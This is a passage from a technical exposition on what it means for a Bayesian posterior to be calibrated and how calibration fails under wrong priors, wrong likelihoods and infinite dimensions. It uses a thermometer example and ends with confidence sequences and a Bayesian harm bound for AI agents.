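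A second overall check, *marginal calibration*, compares the average of all stated beliefs with the distribution of all truths. The unfocused forecaster fails it. Gneiting and Resin prove that passing both checks does not guarantee that the stated probabilities are right. In their example, the outcome falls in a bottom, middle or top range, and the forecaster gives 50% to one range and 25% to each of the others. Each range is the favourite equally often. When the middle range is the favourite, the outcome falls there 80% of the time. When the bottom or top range is the favourite, the outcome falls there 50% of the time, as stated, but it falls in the opposite end 40% of the time and in the middle only 10%. These errors cancel in the PIT values and in the average belief.

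### Calibration given the stated belief

To rule out cancellation, group the cases by the belief itself. A posterior is calibrated given the stated belief if, for every belief Q that the analyst states and every set A,

P(θ ∈ A given that the stated belief is Q) = Q(A)

Statisticians call this *auto-calibration*, and it is what "calibrated posterior" means without a qualifier. Any credible set that the analyst computes from an auto-calibrated belief has its stated coverage, whatever the belief's shape or number of dimensions. This coverage also holds among cases selected on the basis of the belief. A system that acts only when its stated chance of error is low therefore needs auto-calibration, since uniform PIT values over all cases are little evidence of how often it errs in the cases where it acts.

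This sense of calibration is the most that someone who sees only the reported posterior can use, because they cannot distinguish between cases with the same posterior. Among those cases, the stated probabilities equal the actual frequencies.

An analyst seldom states exactly the same belief twice, so there is usually no group of matching cases to count. Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration as very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued quantities. Yes-or-no questions are the exception, because the whole belief is a single probability and an analyst can collect all the cases with a stated 70%. For other quantities, analysts can check parts of the requirement. To check *threshold calibration*, for instance, they group cases by the probability that the belief gives to values at or below some threshold t, then check whether that fraction of the true values in each group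 is at or below t. Threshold calibration supports guarantees about questions such as "is the room above 22 degrees?", but each threshold needs its own check.

### The belief that ignores the data

Suppose an analyst ignores the thermometer and states N(0,1) for every room. Her estimate is then always zero, with a 95% error radius of 1.96. Since room temperatures do follow N(0,1), her average coverage is exactly 95% and her PIT values are uniform. She is even calibrated given the stated belief, because she states the same belief for every room, so all rooms form one group, and N(0,1) is the correct distribution for that group.

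The defect appears when rooms are grouped by their reading. Her interval contains the truth in 74% of rooms that read 3 and 48% of rooms that read 4. Among all rooms that read above 2.5, her coverage is about 72%, while the correct posterior's is still 95%. Her guarantee holds on average over all rooms, but the owner of a particular room learns nothing from it that wasn't known before the measurement.

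Astronomers met this problem when comparing methods for estimating a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by cosmic expansion, from its brightness in a few colours. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven methods on simulated galaxies, along with a deliberately useless one, trainZ, which gives every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set. Because the training galaxies were representative, trainZ beat all eleven on the measures based on PIT values. The other methods scored worse because they made errors in using each galaxy's brightness data, which trainZ ignores, so ranking methods by calibration alone can favour a useless one.

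Many useful posteriors use only part of the information in the data. Suppose the analyst records only whether the reading is above or below zero, and computes the correct posterior from that. She states one of two beliefs, with means of 0.56 and −0.56, and each correctly describes the rooms for which she states it. Cockayne and colleagues call such a belief a *partial posterior*. It is the same for readings of 0.1 and 3, but some analysts choose it to discard features of the data that their model describes badly.

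Such a belief has a larger average error because it leaves information unused. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) calls this increase *grouping loss* and measures it for yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Suppose the question is whether a room is warmer than 20 degrees. The analyst who ignores the data always answers 50% and scores 1/4. The correct probability given the reading is Φ(y/√2), which is uniform between 0 and 1 over all rooms and scores 1/6 on average. The difference of 1/12 is all grouping loss. The analyst can reduce it only by using the readings, because the stated 50% is already correct for the one group it describes.

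### Agreement with the correct posterior

The strongest sense of calibration requires the posterior to equal the actual distribution of true values among cases with the same data, for every possible data set except a collection with total probability zero. The iterated-expectation proof shows that this holds when the prior, likelihood and computation are right. It supports the guarantee "given these data, the error is below r with probability 95%", which remains valid when someone selects cases by their data rather than by the reported posterior.

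This sense is equivalent to the previous one when different data always lead to different beliefs. For the thermometer analyst who states N(y/2, 1/2), each reading y gives a different mean, so grouping rooms by belief is the same as grouping them by reading.

Which posterior is correct depends on what counts as data. A posterior that takes the occupants' complaints into account differs from one that does not, and each is correct for its own data. A guarantee about "this case" therefore always refers to some group of cases. Such a guarantee requires at least calibration given the stated belief, because average coverage would let errors in other groups offset errors in this one. If the user can also see the data, the guarantee requires the stated posterior to agree with the correct one.

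Agreement with the exact posterior is hard to verify because the exact posterior is what the analyst is trying to compute. With continuous data, each data set occurs once and comes with one true value, which could have been drawn from many different distributions. Pooling similar data sets helps only if we assume that the exact posterior changes little between them. A direct check requires a simulation whose prior and likelihood are known and simple enough to yield the exact posterior.

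Even a simulation may not be enough. Schmidt and colleagues knew every simulated galaxy's true redshift, but their simulator produced redshifts and colours by a deterministic procedure, not by drawing from a known joint distribution, so they had no correct posterior to compare with. They used a score instead, the average over galaxies of the squared difference between the stated density q and the correct one, integrated over redshift. Multiplying out the square gives

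loss = average of ∫q(z)² dz − 2 × average of q(z*) + K

where z* is the true redshift. The first two terms need only the stated beliefs and the truths. K depends on the unknown correct posteriors but is the same for every method, so one can rank the methods without it. Without K, trainZ came last at −0.83, and the best method scored −10.60. The ranking exposes a belief that ignores the data, but since K is unknown, it does not show how far even the best method is from the correct posterior.

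### Fixed-truth coverage as a separate demand

Fixed-truth coverage groups cases by the true value. It is neither stronger nor weaker than coverage grouped by belief or data. The belief N(y,1), whose 95% interval is the confidence interval y ± 1.96, has correct fixed-truth coverage at every level. Its PIT value is Φ(θ − y), and θ − y follows N(0,1) for every fixed θ, so the PIT values are uniform. They remain uniform after averaging over any prior, so average coverage is also correct at every level.

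But N(y,1) is not calibrated given the stated belief, because among the rooms for which the analyst states N(3,1), the truths follow N(1.5, 0.5). So fixed-truth coverage is useful to someone who distrusts the prior, but it does not justify a probability statement about a particular room whose reading is 3.

The thermometer is an unusual case because exact fixed-truth coverage is possible. Cockayne and colleagues note that no procedure can be expected to achieve it in general, and that research has therefore concentrated on coverage that becomes correct as the amount of data grows.

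### Strong and weak calibration

Cockayne and colleagues give two definitions that apply to any *learning procedure*, a rule that takes an initial belief μ₀ and data y and returns a belief μ(μ₀, y). Bayesian inference is one such rule. Let P_θ be the distribution of the data when the truth is θ. For a real-valued function f of the unknown, let F be the cumulative distribution function of f(θ) under the returned belief. The procedure is *strongly calibrated* to (μ₀, P) if

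θ ~ μ₀ and y given θ ~ P_θ imply F(f(θ)) ~ Uniform(0,1), for every test function f

The condition requires the PIT values of each allowed one-number summary of the unknown to be uniform. The returned beliefs must have a positive density everywhere, and the allowed summaries, called test functions, are those that turn any such belief into a distribution with a positive density on an interval. If the condition holds for every μ₀ in a set B, the procedure is strongly calibrated to (B, P).

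The procedure is *weakly calibrated* to (μ₀, P) if the returned beliefs average to the initial one:

∬ μ(μ₀, y) dP_θ(y) dμ₀(θ) = μ₀

This is marginal calibration applied to parameters, and it does not require densities. Strong calibration implies it. Calibration given the stated belief implies both this and strong calibration, because within each group f(θ) is then a random draw from its stated distribution. Exact Bayesian inference with the right likelihood is strongly calibrated to every μ₀ with a positive density. So is the procedure that ignores the data and returns μ₀.

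To test the strong definition, we simulate many pairs of truth and data, choose an f, compute its PIT value for each pair, and apply any standard test of uniformity to these values. To test the weak definition, we draw a single value from each returned belief and check whether these values look like a sample from μ₀. The weak test is easier to run because it requires only a draw from each belief, not its distribution function.

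A weakly calibrated procedure can still give intervals that usually miss the truth. An example is "mirror Bayes", which reverses the sign of the reading before applying Bayes' theorem and so returns N(−y/2, 1/2). Its beliefs average to N(0,1), as the correct ones do, so it is weakly calibrated. But after a reading of 3 it centres the belief on −1.5, and among rooms with that reading its 95% interval contains the truth about 1% of the time.

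| Belief after reading y | Average coverage at 95% | Uniform PIT values | Calibrated given the stated belief | Weakly calibrated | Correct fixed-truth coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(y/2, 1/2), the correct posterior | 95% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| N(0, 1), ignoring the data | 95% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| N(y, 1) | 95% | yes | no | no | yes |
| Flat within 1.459 of y/2 | 95% | no | no | no | no |
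| N(−y/2, 1/2), mirror Bayes | 62% | no | no | yes | no |

Whether the strong test detects a failure depends on the choice of f. For a single unknown number, f(θ) = θ can miss a failure, although Cockayne and colleagues suggest that it is enough to detect any. N(y,1) is a counterexample. Its PIT values for θ are uniform, but its beliefs average to N(0,3) instead of N(0,1), so it is neither weakly nor strongly calibrated. Using f(θ) = |θ|, the room's distance from 20 degrees, reveals the failure, because the PIT values then average 0.30 instead of 0.5. No choice of f reveals a failure in the belief that ignores the data, because that belief is strongly calibrated. Simulation-based calibration can detect that this belief ignores the data only if the test quantity also involves the data.

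In experiments, the weak test often missed errors that the strong test found. Cockayne and colleagues examined five methods that solve differential equations and return a distribution over the solution. On a predator-prey model, the strong test decisively rejected nearly all of them, and the weak test rejected none. But the stronger definition does not always give the more sensitive test. For an approximate method that keeps parameter values whose simulated data are close to the real data, the weak test detected errors at all ten tolerances, while the strong test missed them at the two loosest. The weak test required little enough computation to run on a million simulated cases, while the strong test was run on ten thousand.

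### Calibration under a misspecified likelihood

The process that generates the data in these tests can differ from the analyst's likelihood. Cockayne and colleagues use this to study a procedure with the prior N(0,3) and the likelihood N(θ,1) when some readings are contaminated. A reading comes from N(θ,1), as assumed, with probability 1 − ε, and from N(5,1), whatever θ is, with probability ε.

Cockayne and colleagues compare ordinary Bayesian inference with *fractional posteriors*, which raise the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1 so that the data count for less. Statisticians have proposed these to protect against misspecification. They ran the strong test with f(θ) = θ on the ordinary posterior and on fractional posteriors with t = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Only ordinary Bayesian inference without contamination passed. With contamination, the fractional posteriors gave PIT values slightly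 closer to uniform than the ordinary posterior did, but the test still strongly rejected them.

A method can make a posterior calibrated in one sense but not in the others. For a single reading with ε = 10%, the ordinary posterior is N(0.75y, 0.75), and its 95% interval contains the truth 87% of the time. The fractional posterior with t = 0.2 is N(0.375y, 1.875), and its 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time. But its 50% interval contains the truth 55% of the time, and after a reading of 5, which is contaminated with probability 83%, its 95% interval contains the truth only 70% of the time.

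## What happens when the prior is wrong

The thermometer analyst's likelihood and computation are still correct, but true room temperatures now vary more than she assumes. They follow N(0,4), with a standard deviation of 2, while she uses the prior N(0,1). Her posterior is therefore still N(y/2, 1/2), with a 95% error radius of 1.386.

The analyst's error is (θ − ε)/2, where ε is the thermometer's error. The variance of her error is now (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 instead of 0.5, so its standard deviation is 1.118. Her error stays within 1.386, the half-width of her 95% interval, in only 78.5% of rooms. The interval therefore misses θ in 21.5% of rooms instead of the 5% she expects.

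### Striking readings

Coverage now depends on the reading. Among rooms with reading y, the true values follow N(0.8y, 0.8), but the analyst centres her posterior on 0.5y. The gap between the two centres grows as y moves away from 0, so her interval covers the true value least often for the most extreme readings.

| Standard deviation of true values | Average coverage | Coverage at y = 0 | Coverage at y = 3 | Coverage at y = 5 |
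|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 86% | 40% |
| 1, as assumed | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 88% | 70% | 45% |

With the right prior, the analyst could publish results only for rooms with readings above 2.5 and still have 95% coverage. If the true values instead have a standard deviation of 2, her coverage in those rooms is 62%. Readings that high are also more common than she expects, in 13% of rooms instead of 4%.

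Liu and colleagues express the damage as a reweighting of the stated belief. If q(θ) is the stated posterior density, the actual frequency is

P(θ ∈ C given y) = ∫ r(θ) q(θ) dθ, integrated over C

where r(θ) is the correct posterior density divided by the stated one. The likelihood cancels in this ratio. What remains, apart from a constant that depends on y, is the true prior density divided by the assumed one, here ½ exp(3θ²/8). This equals one half at 20 degrees and about 200 at four degrees away, so rooms that far out are about 200 times as common as the analyst assumes. After a reading of 5, the correct posterior is centred on 4, and her interval ends at 3.89.

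A prior that is too wide raises average coverage but can lower coverage at extreme readings. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, average coverage is 98.7%, but coverage at a reading of 3 is 86% because the analyst trusts that reading too much. Only 0.7% of rooms give readings at least that far from zero, so they barely affect the average. Coverage also falls when the prior has the right width but the wrong centre. It is 89% if rooms average 21 degrees instead of 20, and 71% if they average 22.

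### More readings in the same room

With n readings in each room, the analyst's posterior is N(nȳ/(n+1), 1/(n+1)), where ȳ is their average. The variance of her actual error, divided by the variance she states, is

(n + 4) / (n + 1)

This ratio is 2.5 for one reading, 1.27 for ten and 1.03 for a hundred. Average coverage rises from 78.5% to 91.8% and then to 94.7%.

The *Bernstein-von Mises theorem* generalises this. Suppose n independent observations come from the likelihood with true parameter θ₀. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. Its variance is 1/(nI), where I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one observation reveals about θ. The estimate itself varies around θ₀ with the same variance from one data set to another. A 95% credible set therefore approaches a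 95% confidence set, and its fixed-truth coverage approaches 95% whatever the prior. The usual version of the theorem needs these conditions:

- The likelihood is right and varies smoothly with the parameter.
- The number of parameters is finite and stays the same as data accumulate.
- Different parameter values produce distinguishable data.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.

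The last condition excludes dogmatic priors. If the analyst's prior gives no probability to temperatures above 22 degrees, no number of readings will convince her that the temperature is 23 degrees.

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. For the thermometer, the prior pulls the estimate towards zero by θ/(n+1), while chance errors have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the pull becomes negligible only when n is large compared with θ². When θ is 3, fixed-truth coverage is 41% with one reading, 86% with ten and 94% with a hundred. When θ is 10, it is only 83% even with a hundred.

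The readings must also all measure the same unknown. If an analyst takes one reading in each of a thousand rooms, each room has its own θ, so her average coverage remains 78.5%. Liu and colleagues list the theorem among the usual defences of default priors in psychology, but object that many studies have too few participants for it to help.

### When the unknown is a whole function

A function, such as the temperature at every point along a corridor, has infinitely many unknowns. It can be written as a sum of waves, where the kth wave has an unknown coefficient θₖ. An analyst who expects a smooth function might use the prior N(0, 1/k²) for θₖ, so that the coefficients of rapid waves (large k) are probably small. If the data measure each coefficient with error variance 1/n, the posterior variance of θₖ is 1/(k² + n).

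The data largely determine the posterior for waves with k well below √n, and the prior largely determines it for waves with k well above √n. More data move this boundary to higher k, but infinitely many coefficients always lie beyond it. At the boundary, prior and data have equal weight, as they do for a room with a single reading. If the true coefficients have twice the standard deviation that the prior assumes, the 95% interval for a coefficient at the boundary contains the true value only 78.5% of the time, however large n is.

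The result is worse for the function as a whole, with error measured by the sum of squared errors in the coefficients. For large n, the posterior mean of this sum is about π/(2√n), but its actual average is about 5π/(4√n), which is 2.5 times as large. In both cases the sum has many small, independent terms, so its relative variation shrinks as n grows. The probability that the credible ball, the set of all functions within a certain distance of the estimate, contains the true function therefore tends to zero as n grows.

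Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) show a similar failure in a simulation in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. They drew a function from one Gaussian process and computed posteriors using another with different settings. The posterior band was too narrow after three observations and still too narrow after sixty. They link this to earlier results by Cox (1993) and Freedman (1999) on the failure of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem in infinite dimensions.

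### The false confidence theorem

Some critics object to posterior probabilities even when the data are plentiful and there are few parameters. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) starts from the problem of predicting whether two satellites will collide. Operators use noisy tracking data to estimate the distance between the satellites at closest approach, then compute a posterior probability that this distance is less than R, the satellites' combined radius.

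Let S be the standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction. If S is ten times R, the posterior probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a head-on hit. Poorer data reduce it further, because they spread the posterior over a larger area while the collision zone stays the same size. A group at NASA's Goddard centre treated a probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule would detect 91% of impending head-on collisions when S is ten times R, and none when S is more than about 34 times R. For a combined radius R of five metres, that limit is about 170 metres, and values of S in the hundreds of metres are usual.

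Their theorem applies to any posterior whose density is bounded. For any true value θ and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and satisfies

P(Q(A given y) ≥ 1 − α, given θ) ≥ p

In words, some false statement receives a posterior probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of data sets.

The proof uses a neighbourhood of the true value so small that the posterior can give it very little probability, and defines A as everything outside it. The thermometer analyst's posterior density never exceeds 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so an interval 0.088 degrees wide never receives more than 5% probability. If a room is exactly two degrees above 20, she will give at least 95% probability to the false statement "θ is not within 0.044 of 2", whatever the thermometer reads.

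The argument holds even when the prior is right, and it is consistent with average coverage. If her prior is right, very few rooms are within 0.044 of 2, and the statement is true in at least 95% of the rooms with any given reading. The theorem groups cases by the true value, while the Bayesian guarantee groups them by the data. For the satellites, suppose the true offsets are spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error. Then 0.5% of encounters with a head-on estimate and S = 10R end in a collision, matching the stated probability, but every one of those collisions was given a 99.5% probability of safety.

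Balch and colleagues conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about using probability for such questions. They trace the problem to additivity: a posterior must assign to "no collision" whatever probability it does not assign to "collision", even when the data support neither. They recommend measures of belief that need not add up to one. But the theorem only proves that affected statements exist, and Ryan Martin, one of its authors, concedes in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) that this alone may not be a serious concern. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for a statement to be unaffected. For example, the posterior N(y,1) assigns a probability of 95% or more to a false statement of the form "θ is below k" in at most 5% of data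 sets.

Whether false confidence matters depends on the question. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) reports the worst cases among nonlinear functions of several parameters. In one example, an analyst estimates the ratio of two means whose true values are 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio is 10. With 100 observations of each quantity, a noise standard deviation of 1 and flat priors, the posterior gives the range from 6 to 14 a probability of 5% or less in over 80% of data sets. The standard error of the second mean is ten times the mean, so the data barely constrain the ratio, and the posterior's shape comes largely from the priors.

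The satellite example has the same structure. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reduce it to two position offsets with flat priors. A flat prior over a plane is far from flat over distance, since it gives four times as much weight to distances below 2d as to distances below d. In their example, the estimated distance is 5, the noise is 2.5, the collision radius is 2 and the true distance is 1.99. The posterior's 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, so it misses the true distance.

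Cunen and colleagues recommend a *confidence distribution*, which looks like a posterior but has correct fixed-truth coverage by construction. For the same data, its 90% interval is 0 to 8.63, and its confidence in a collision is 22%, compared with about 5% for the posterior. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the false confidence theorem does not apply to it, because it puts some of its confidence on a single value instead of having a bounded density. In this example, it puts 13.5% on a distance of exactly zero. Few people would believe that about two satellites, so the distribution has correct coverage but does not describe a plausible belief.

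### Default priors in simulations

Liu and colleagues ran two simulation studies to test how much harm the usual default priors do when the likelihood is correct, with 512 replications per condition. In each replication, they generated parameters and data, then checked at every probability level whether the credible set contained the true parameters.

In the first study, a regression on 3 or 10 variables determined both the mean and the spread of an outcome, which gave 6 or 20 unknown coefficients. Each data set had 100 observations. They generated the coefficients in three ways:

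- Random coefficients came from normal distributions that matched neither prior.
- Fixed coefficients were 1 for the mean and 0.2 for the logarithm of the spread.
- Heavy-tailed coefficients came from a Student t distribution with scale 0.5, which was also one of the two priors.

The other prior was a t distribution with scale 25, which many analysts would call weakly informative.

With 6 coefficients, exact posteriors, computed by random sampling, did fairly well, missing the true values slightly too often for random coefficients and more often for fixed ones. With 20 coefficients, credible regions for all coefficients at once missed too often in both scenarios. When the heavy-tailed prior was correct, its posteriors passed, as theory predicts. The weak prior's intervals for single coefficients mostly had the stated coverage, but its regions for all 20 coefficients still missed much too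 often, so using a vague prior did not prevent miscalibration. In the heavy-tailed scenario with 20 coefficients, the sampler failed to converge in 142 to 150 of the 512 replications, and the main results for exact posteriors exclude those replications.

The second study used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among several scores by one unobserved trait. Each of 100 people had 5 or 15 scores, and the trait explained a random share of each score's variance, either 30% or 70%. The exact posteriors' error guarantees held in every condition, though some posteriors were too cautious, especially under the weaker prior. Neither the number of parameters nor the sample size explains the difference from the first study, since the larger factor model had 30 parameters. A default prior that works in one model may therefore fail in another of similar size.

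Results are more favourable in clinical prediction. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) simulated models that estimate a patient's risk of an outcome from 5, 10 or 30 predictors. They compared four priors: a flat prior, the Jeffreys prior (proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information), a log-F prior that makes very large effects improbable, and a Gaussian prior with a width set by the data. None was exactly right, because the true coefficients came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. For speed, they approximated each posterior with a normal distribution, and they also computed a Gaussian-prior posterior by sampling.

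| Prior | Coverage of 95% intervals, 2.5 events per predictor | Coverage, 10 events per predictor | True risk below the stated median, 2.5 events per predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.5% | 94.8% | 41.5% |
| Jeffreys | 95.5% | 95.2% | 51.8% |
| log-F | 95.4% | 95.2% | 43.4% |
| Gaussian, approximate | 91.9% | 93.2% | 52.9% |
| Gaussian, by sampling | 95.0% | 95.1% | 46.1% |

An event is a patient who has the outcome, so 2.5 events per predictor is a small data set. Even there, only the approximate Gaussian posterior has coverage clearly below 95%. Sampling brings the coverage back to 95%, which suggests that the approximation causes more of the shortfall than the prior does. The last column shows an error that can't be seen from the coverage of the 95% intervals. Under the flat prior, the true risk is above the posterior median in 58.5% of cases, so the posterior tends to underestimate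 risk.

These averages cover many simulated models, and coverage among the patients of a single model varied from one data set to the next with a standard deviation of 6 to 13 percentage points. All patients share the same estimated coefficients, so their intervals tend to miss together. Some of the models lacked predictors that affected the outcome. For those, Sadatsafavi and Riley checked whether an interval contained the best risk estimate the model could give, which may differ from the patient's actual risk.

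### Widening the credible sets by simulation

Liu and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the shape of the analyst's credible regions but changes the probability attached to each. For each parameter value θ on the boundary of a region around the estimate, they simulate data sets with θ as the truth and compute the posterior for each. They then record how often θ is at least as far from the new estimate as it is from the original estimate. This proportion is a p-value for θ, and the region's corrected α is the largest p-value on its boundary. A region with a corrected α of 5% has fixed-truth coverage of at least 95% for every true value.

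In the thermometer example, one can calculate the corrected 95% radius around y/2 by hand. It is 1.645 + |y|/2, which gives 1.645 after a reading of 0 and 3.14 after a reading of 3. The frequentist interval y ± 1.96 has the same coverage guarantee and a smaller radius at 3. The corrected interval is wider there because it is still centred on y/2, which the prior has pulled towards zero.

With 20 parameters, the boundary is too large to check point by point, so Liu and colleagues search it with an algorithm that takes small random steps towards higher p-values. They used 50,000 steps in the simulations. The repaired regions met their error guarantees in almost all conditions of the regression study. In the factor analysis, the repair also corrected the original posteriors, which were too conservative. On real data from 82 patients with depression, the repair weakened, from strong to moderate,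 the evidence that the spread of depression scores depends on how fatalistic a patient is.

The repair requires the right likelihood, continuous data and repeated fitting of the model. Its wider regions make real effects harder to detect. Its results can also change if the analyst places the prior on a transformed version of the parameters.

### Priors matched to coverage

Another response is to use a *matching prior*, chosen so that the fixed-truth coverage of its credible sets equals, or nearly equals, their posterior probability. For a single parameter, the Jeffreys prior usually matches them approximately for one-sided intervals, and in some models exactly.

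Carmichael and Williams give a case where calibration is exact. The data are n draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown limit θ, and the Jeffreys prior is 1/θ. If M is the largest draw, the posterior probability that θ exceeds some value t ≥ M is (M/t)ⁿ. The posterior therefore gives probability 1 − α to values below t = Mα^(−1/n). The true limit exceeds this t exactly when every draw is below θα^(1/n), which happens with probability α. The coverage for a fixed true θ therefore equals the posterior probability for every θ and every n.

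For the thermometer, the matching prior is flat and gives the belief N(y,1), whose 95% interval has 95% coverage for every true temperature. But when the true temperatures have a standard deviation of 2, the interval's coverage given the reading falls from 97% at y = 0 to 86% at y = 5. A prior also matches only for the quantity the analyst chose it for. In the satellite problem, the flat prior matches for each position offset separately but not for the distance.

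### The subjectivist reply

A subjectivist rejects the demand for fixed-truth coverage. The analyst knows the reading but not the true value, so she can't use the fact that coverage is 41% in rooms where θ is 3. Her posterior combines the reading with what she knew before. If she gives up its probabilities to improve coverage at values she considers improbable, she no longer acts on her own beliefs. On this view, the false confidence theorem describes how often a well-informed person is misled when the true value is one they had good reason to consider improbable.

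This reply is sound against the theorem, provided the prior is a real opinion, but not against the 78.5% figure, which is an average over actual rooms. The subjectivist can only add that the analyst had no reason to expect that figure. That may excuse her, but someone who relies on her error radius is still wrong more than four times as often as the report implies.

Many applied statisticians cannot defend their posteriors as coherent with their beliefs, because they do not believe their priors. Liu and colleagues point out that psychologists rarely justify their priors as beliefs and mostly use defaults for convenience. These analysts need evidence about how often their inferences are wrong instead.

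### Sets that need no correct prior

An analyst can keep Bayes' theorem and still get a guarantee that does not depend on the prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use the ratio of prior density to posterior density. By Bayes' theorem, after n readings this ratio is

R(θ) = p(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ)

Each new reading y multiplies R(θ) by p(y | earlier readings) / p(y | θ). If θ is the true value and the likelihood is right, y has density p(y | θ), and the expected value of this factor is

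∫ [p(y | earlier readings) / p(y | θ)] p(y | θ) dy = ∫ p(y | earlier readings) dy = 1

So at the true value, R starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value. It is a martingale, like the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets.

*Ville's inequality* limits how large such a fortune can become. The gambler starts with 1 and stops as soon as he has 1/δ. Because the bets are fair, his expected fortune cannot exceed 1. If he reaches 1/δ with probability q, his expected fortune is at least q/δ, so q is at most δ. The probability that R ever reaches 1/δ at the true value is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of all θ whose posterior density exceeds δ times their prior density contains the truth at every sample size, and therefore at any stopping time.

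After one thermometer reading, the posterior density divided by the prior density is √2 exp(−(y − θ)²/2 + y²/4). This exceeds δ when

(θ − y)² < ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ) + y²/2

For δ = 0.05, the set is centred on the reading y, with a half-width of 2.59 at y = 0 and 3.34 at y = 3, where it runs from −0.34 to 6.34. The credible set has a half-width of 1.386 in both cases.

Most of the extra width is needed to keep the error guarantee valid whenever the analyst stops. After a single reading, the set contains the truth more than 99% of the time whether θ is 0 or 3, because the 5% limit on errors covers all later readings too. An analyst who plans one reading and distrusts her prior does better with y ± 1.96. The set is more useful to an analyst who keeps taking readings until her interval excludes 20 degrees. If the room is at exactly 20 degrees, her credible interval is certain to exclude the truth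 eventually, while the probability that the ratio set ever excludes it is at most 5%.

A bad prior makes the confidence set wider but preserves its coverage. At a reading of 10, which the prior N(0,1) makes almost impossible, the half-width is 7.5. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the widening to be moderate when they drew balls from an urn of 650 green and 350 red ones. Priors concentrated near the true count gave the narrowest sets. Priors that put almost no probability there gave wider sets, which still shrank to the exact count once every ball had been drawn. Neiswanger and Ramdas applied the method to their misspecified Gaussian process. Their band started very wide and narrowed as they added observations, and the guarantee still held. They had to assume some limit on how rough the function can be, because otherwise an observation at one point would not constrain the function's value at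 the next.

Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals*, define a *support interval* as the parameter values under which the data are at least k times as probable as under a specified alternative. With the prior as the alternative and k = 1/20, this is the ratio set for δ = 0.05. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) reviews a 1970 version of the ratio set that needs no prior. This version replaces p(y | earlier readings) with the likelihood at an estimate made before y arrived, which also integrates to one over y.

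None of these sets gives the probability that it contains the true temperature, given the data. In a building where every room is at exactly 20 degrees, a reading of 4 gives a ratio set from 0.17 to 7.83, which excludes the true temperature in every room with that reading. Such readings are rare enough that the overall guarantee still holds, but a user who has just seen a 4 cannot assign 95% probability to this room's set without trusting a prior.

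### A bound that needs prior probability on the truth

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same inequality to limit the risk of an AI system's actions. Here the unknown is which hypothesis in a countable list describes the world. Each hypothesis fully describes how the observations arise and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. If the true hypothesis has prior probability π, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δπ.

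This leads to a cautious rule, which is to rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. That combined probability is at most 1, so if α is below δπ, the true hypothesis stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, an action's true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm that any listed hypothesis assigns to that action.

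The bound requires π to be positive, and choosing a safe α requires a lower limit on π. In the experiment, a simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The prior was uniform over 1,024 reward rules, giving each a probability of 1/1,024. At that probability, δ = 5% requires α to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the rejection rule blocked almost every action, which kept the agent safe but earned it little reward. With α close to 1, it allowed dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the probability of harm over the posterior.

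The thermometer analyst needed only a positive prior density around the truth, because she took the likelihood as given. In Bengio and colleagues' framework, each hypothesis includes its own likelihood, so the prior can put probability on the truth only if at least one hypothesis on the list correctly describes the entire process that generated the data. They name removing this requirement as an open problem.

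## What happens when the likelihood or the computation is wrong

A wrong prior does less harm as readings accumulate in the same room, but a wrong likelihood can do more. Suppose real room temperatures follow the prior N(0,1), but the thermometer's errors have a variance of 4 and the analyst still assumes 1. After n readings she states N(nȳ/(n+1), 1/(n+1)), as before. The variance of her actual error, divided by the variance she states, is

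(4n + 1) / (n + 1)

This ratio is 2.5 for one reading and approaches 4 as n grows. A constant bias is worse. If the errors have the assumed variance but the thermometer always reads half a degree too high, her intervals shrink around the wrong temperature.

| Readings in the room | Coverage, true temperatures vary more than assumed | Coverage, thermometer errors vary more than assumed | Coverage, thermometer reads 0.5 too high |
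|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 94% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 67.5% | 0.1% |

The prior enters Bayes' theorem once, while the likelihood enters once per reading, so its errors accumulate along with the data.

### The parameter closest to the truth

Let g be the density that the readings really come from. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from g to the model's density at θ is

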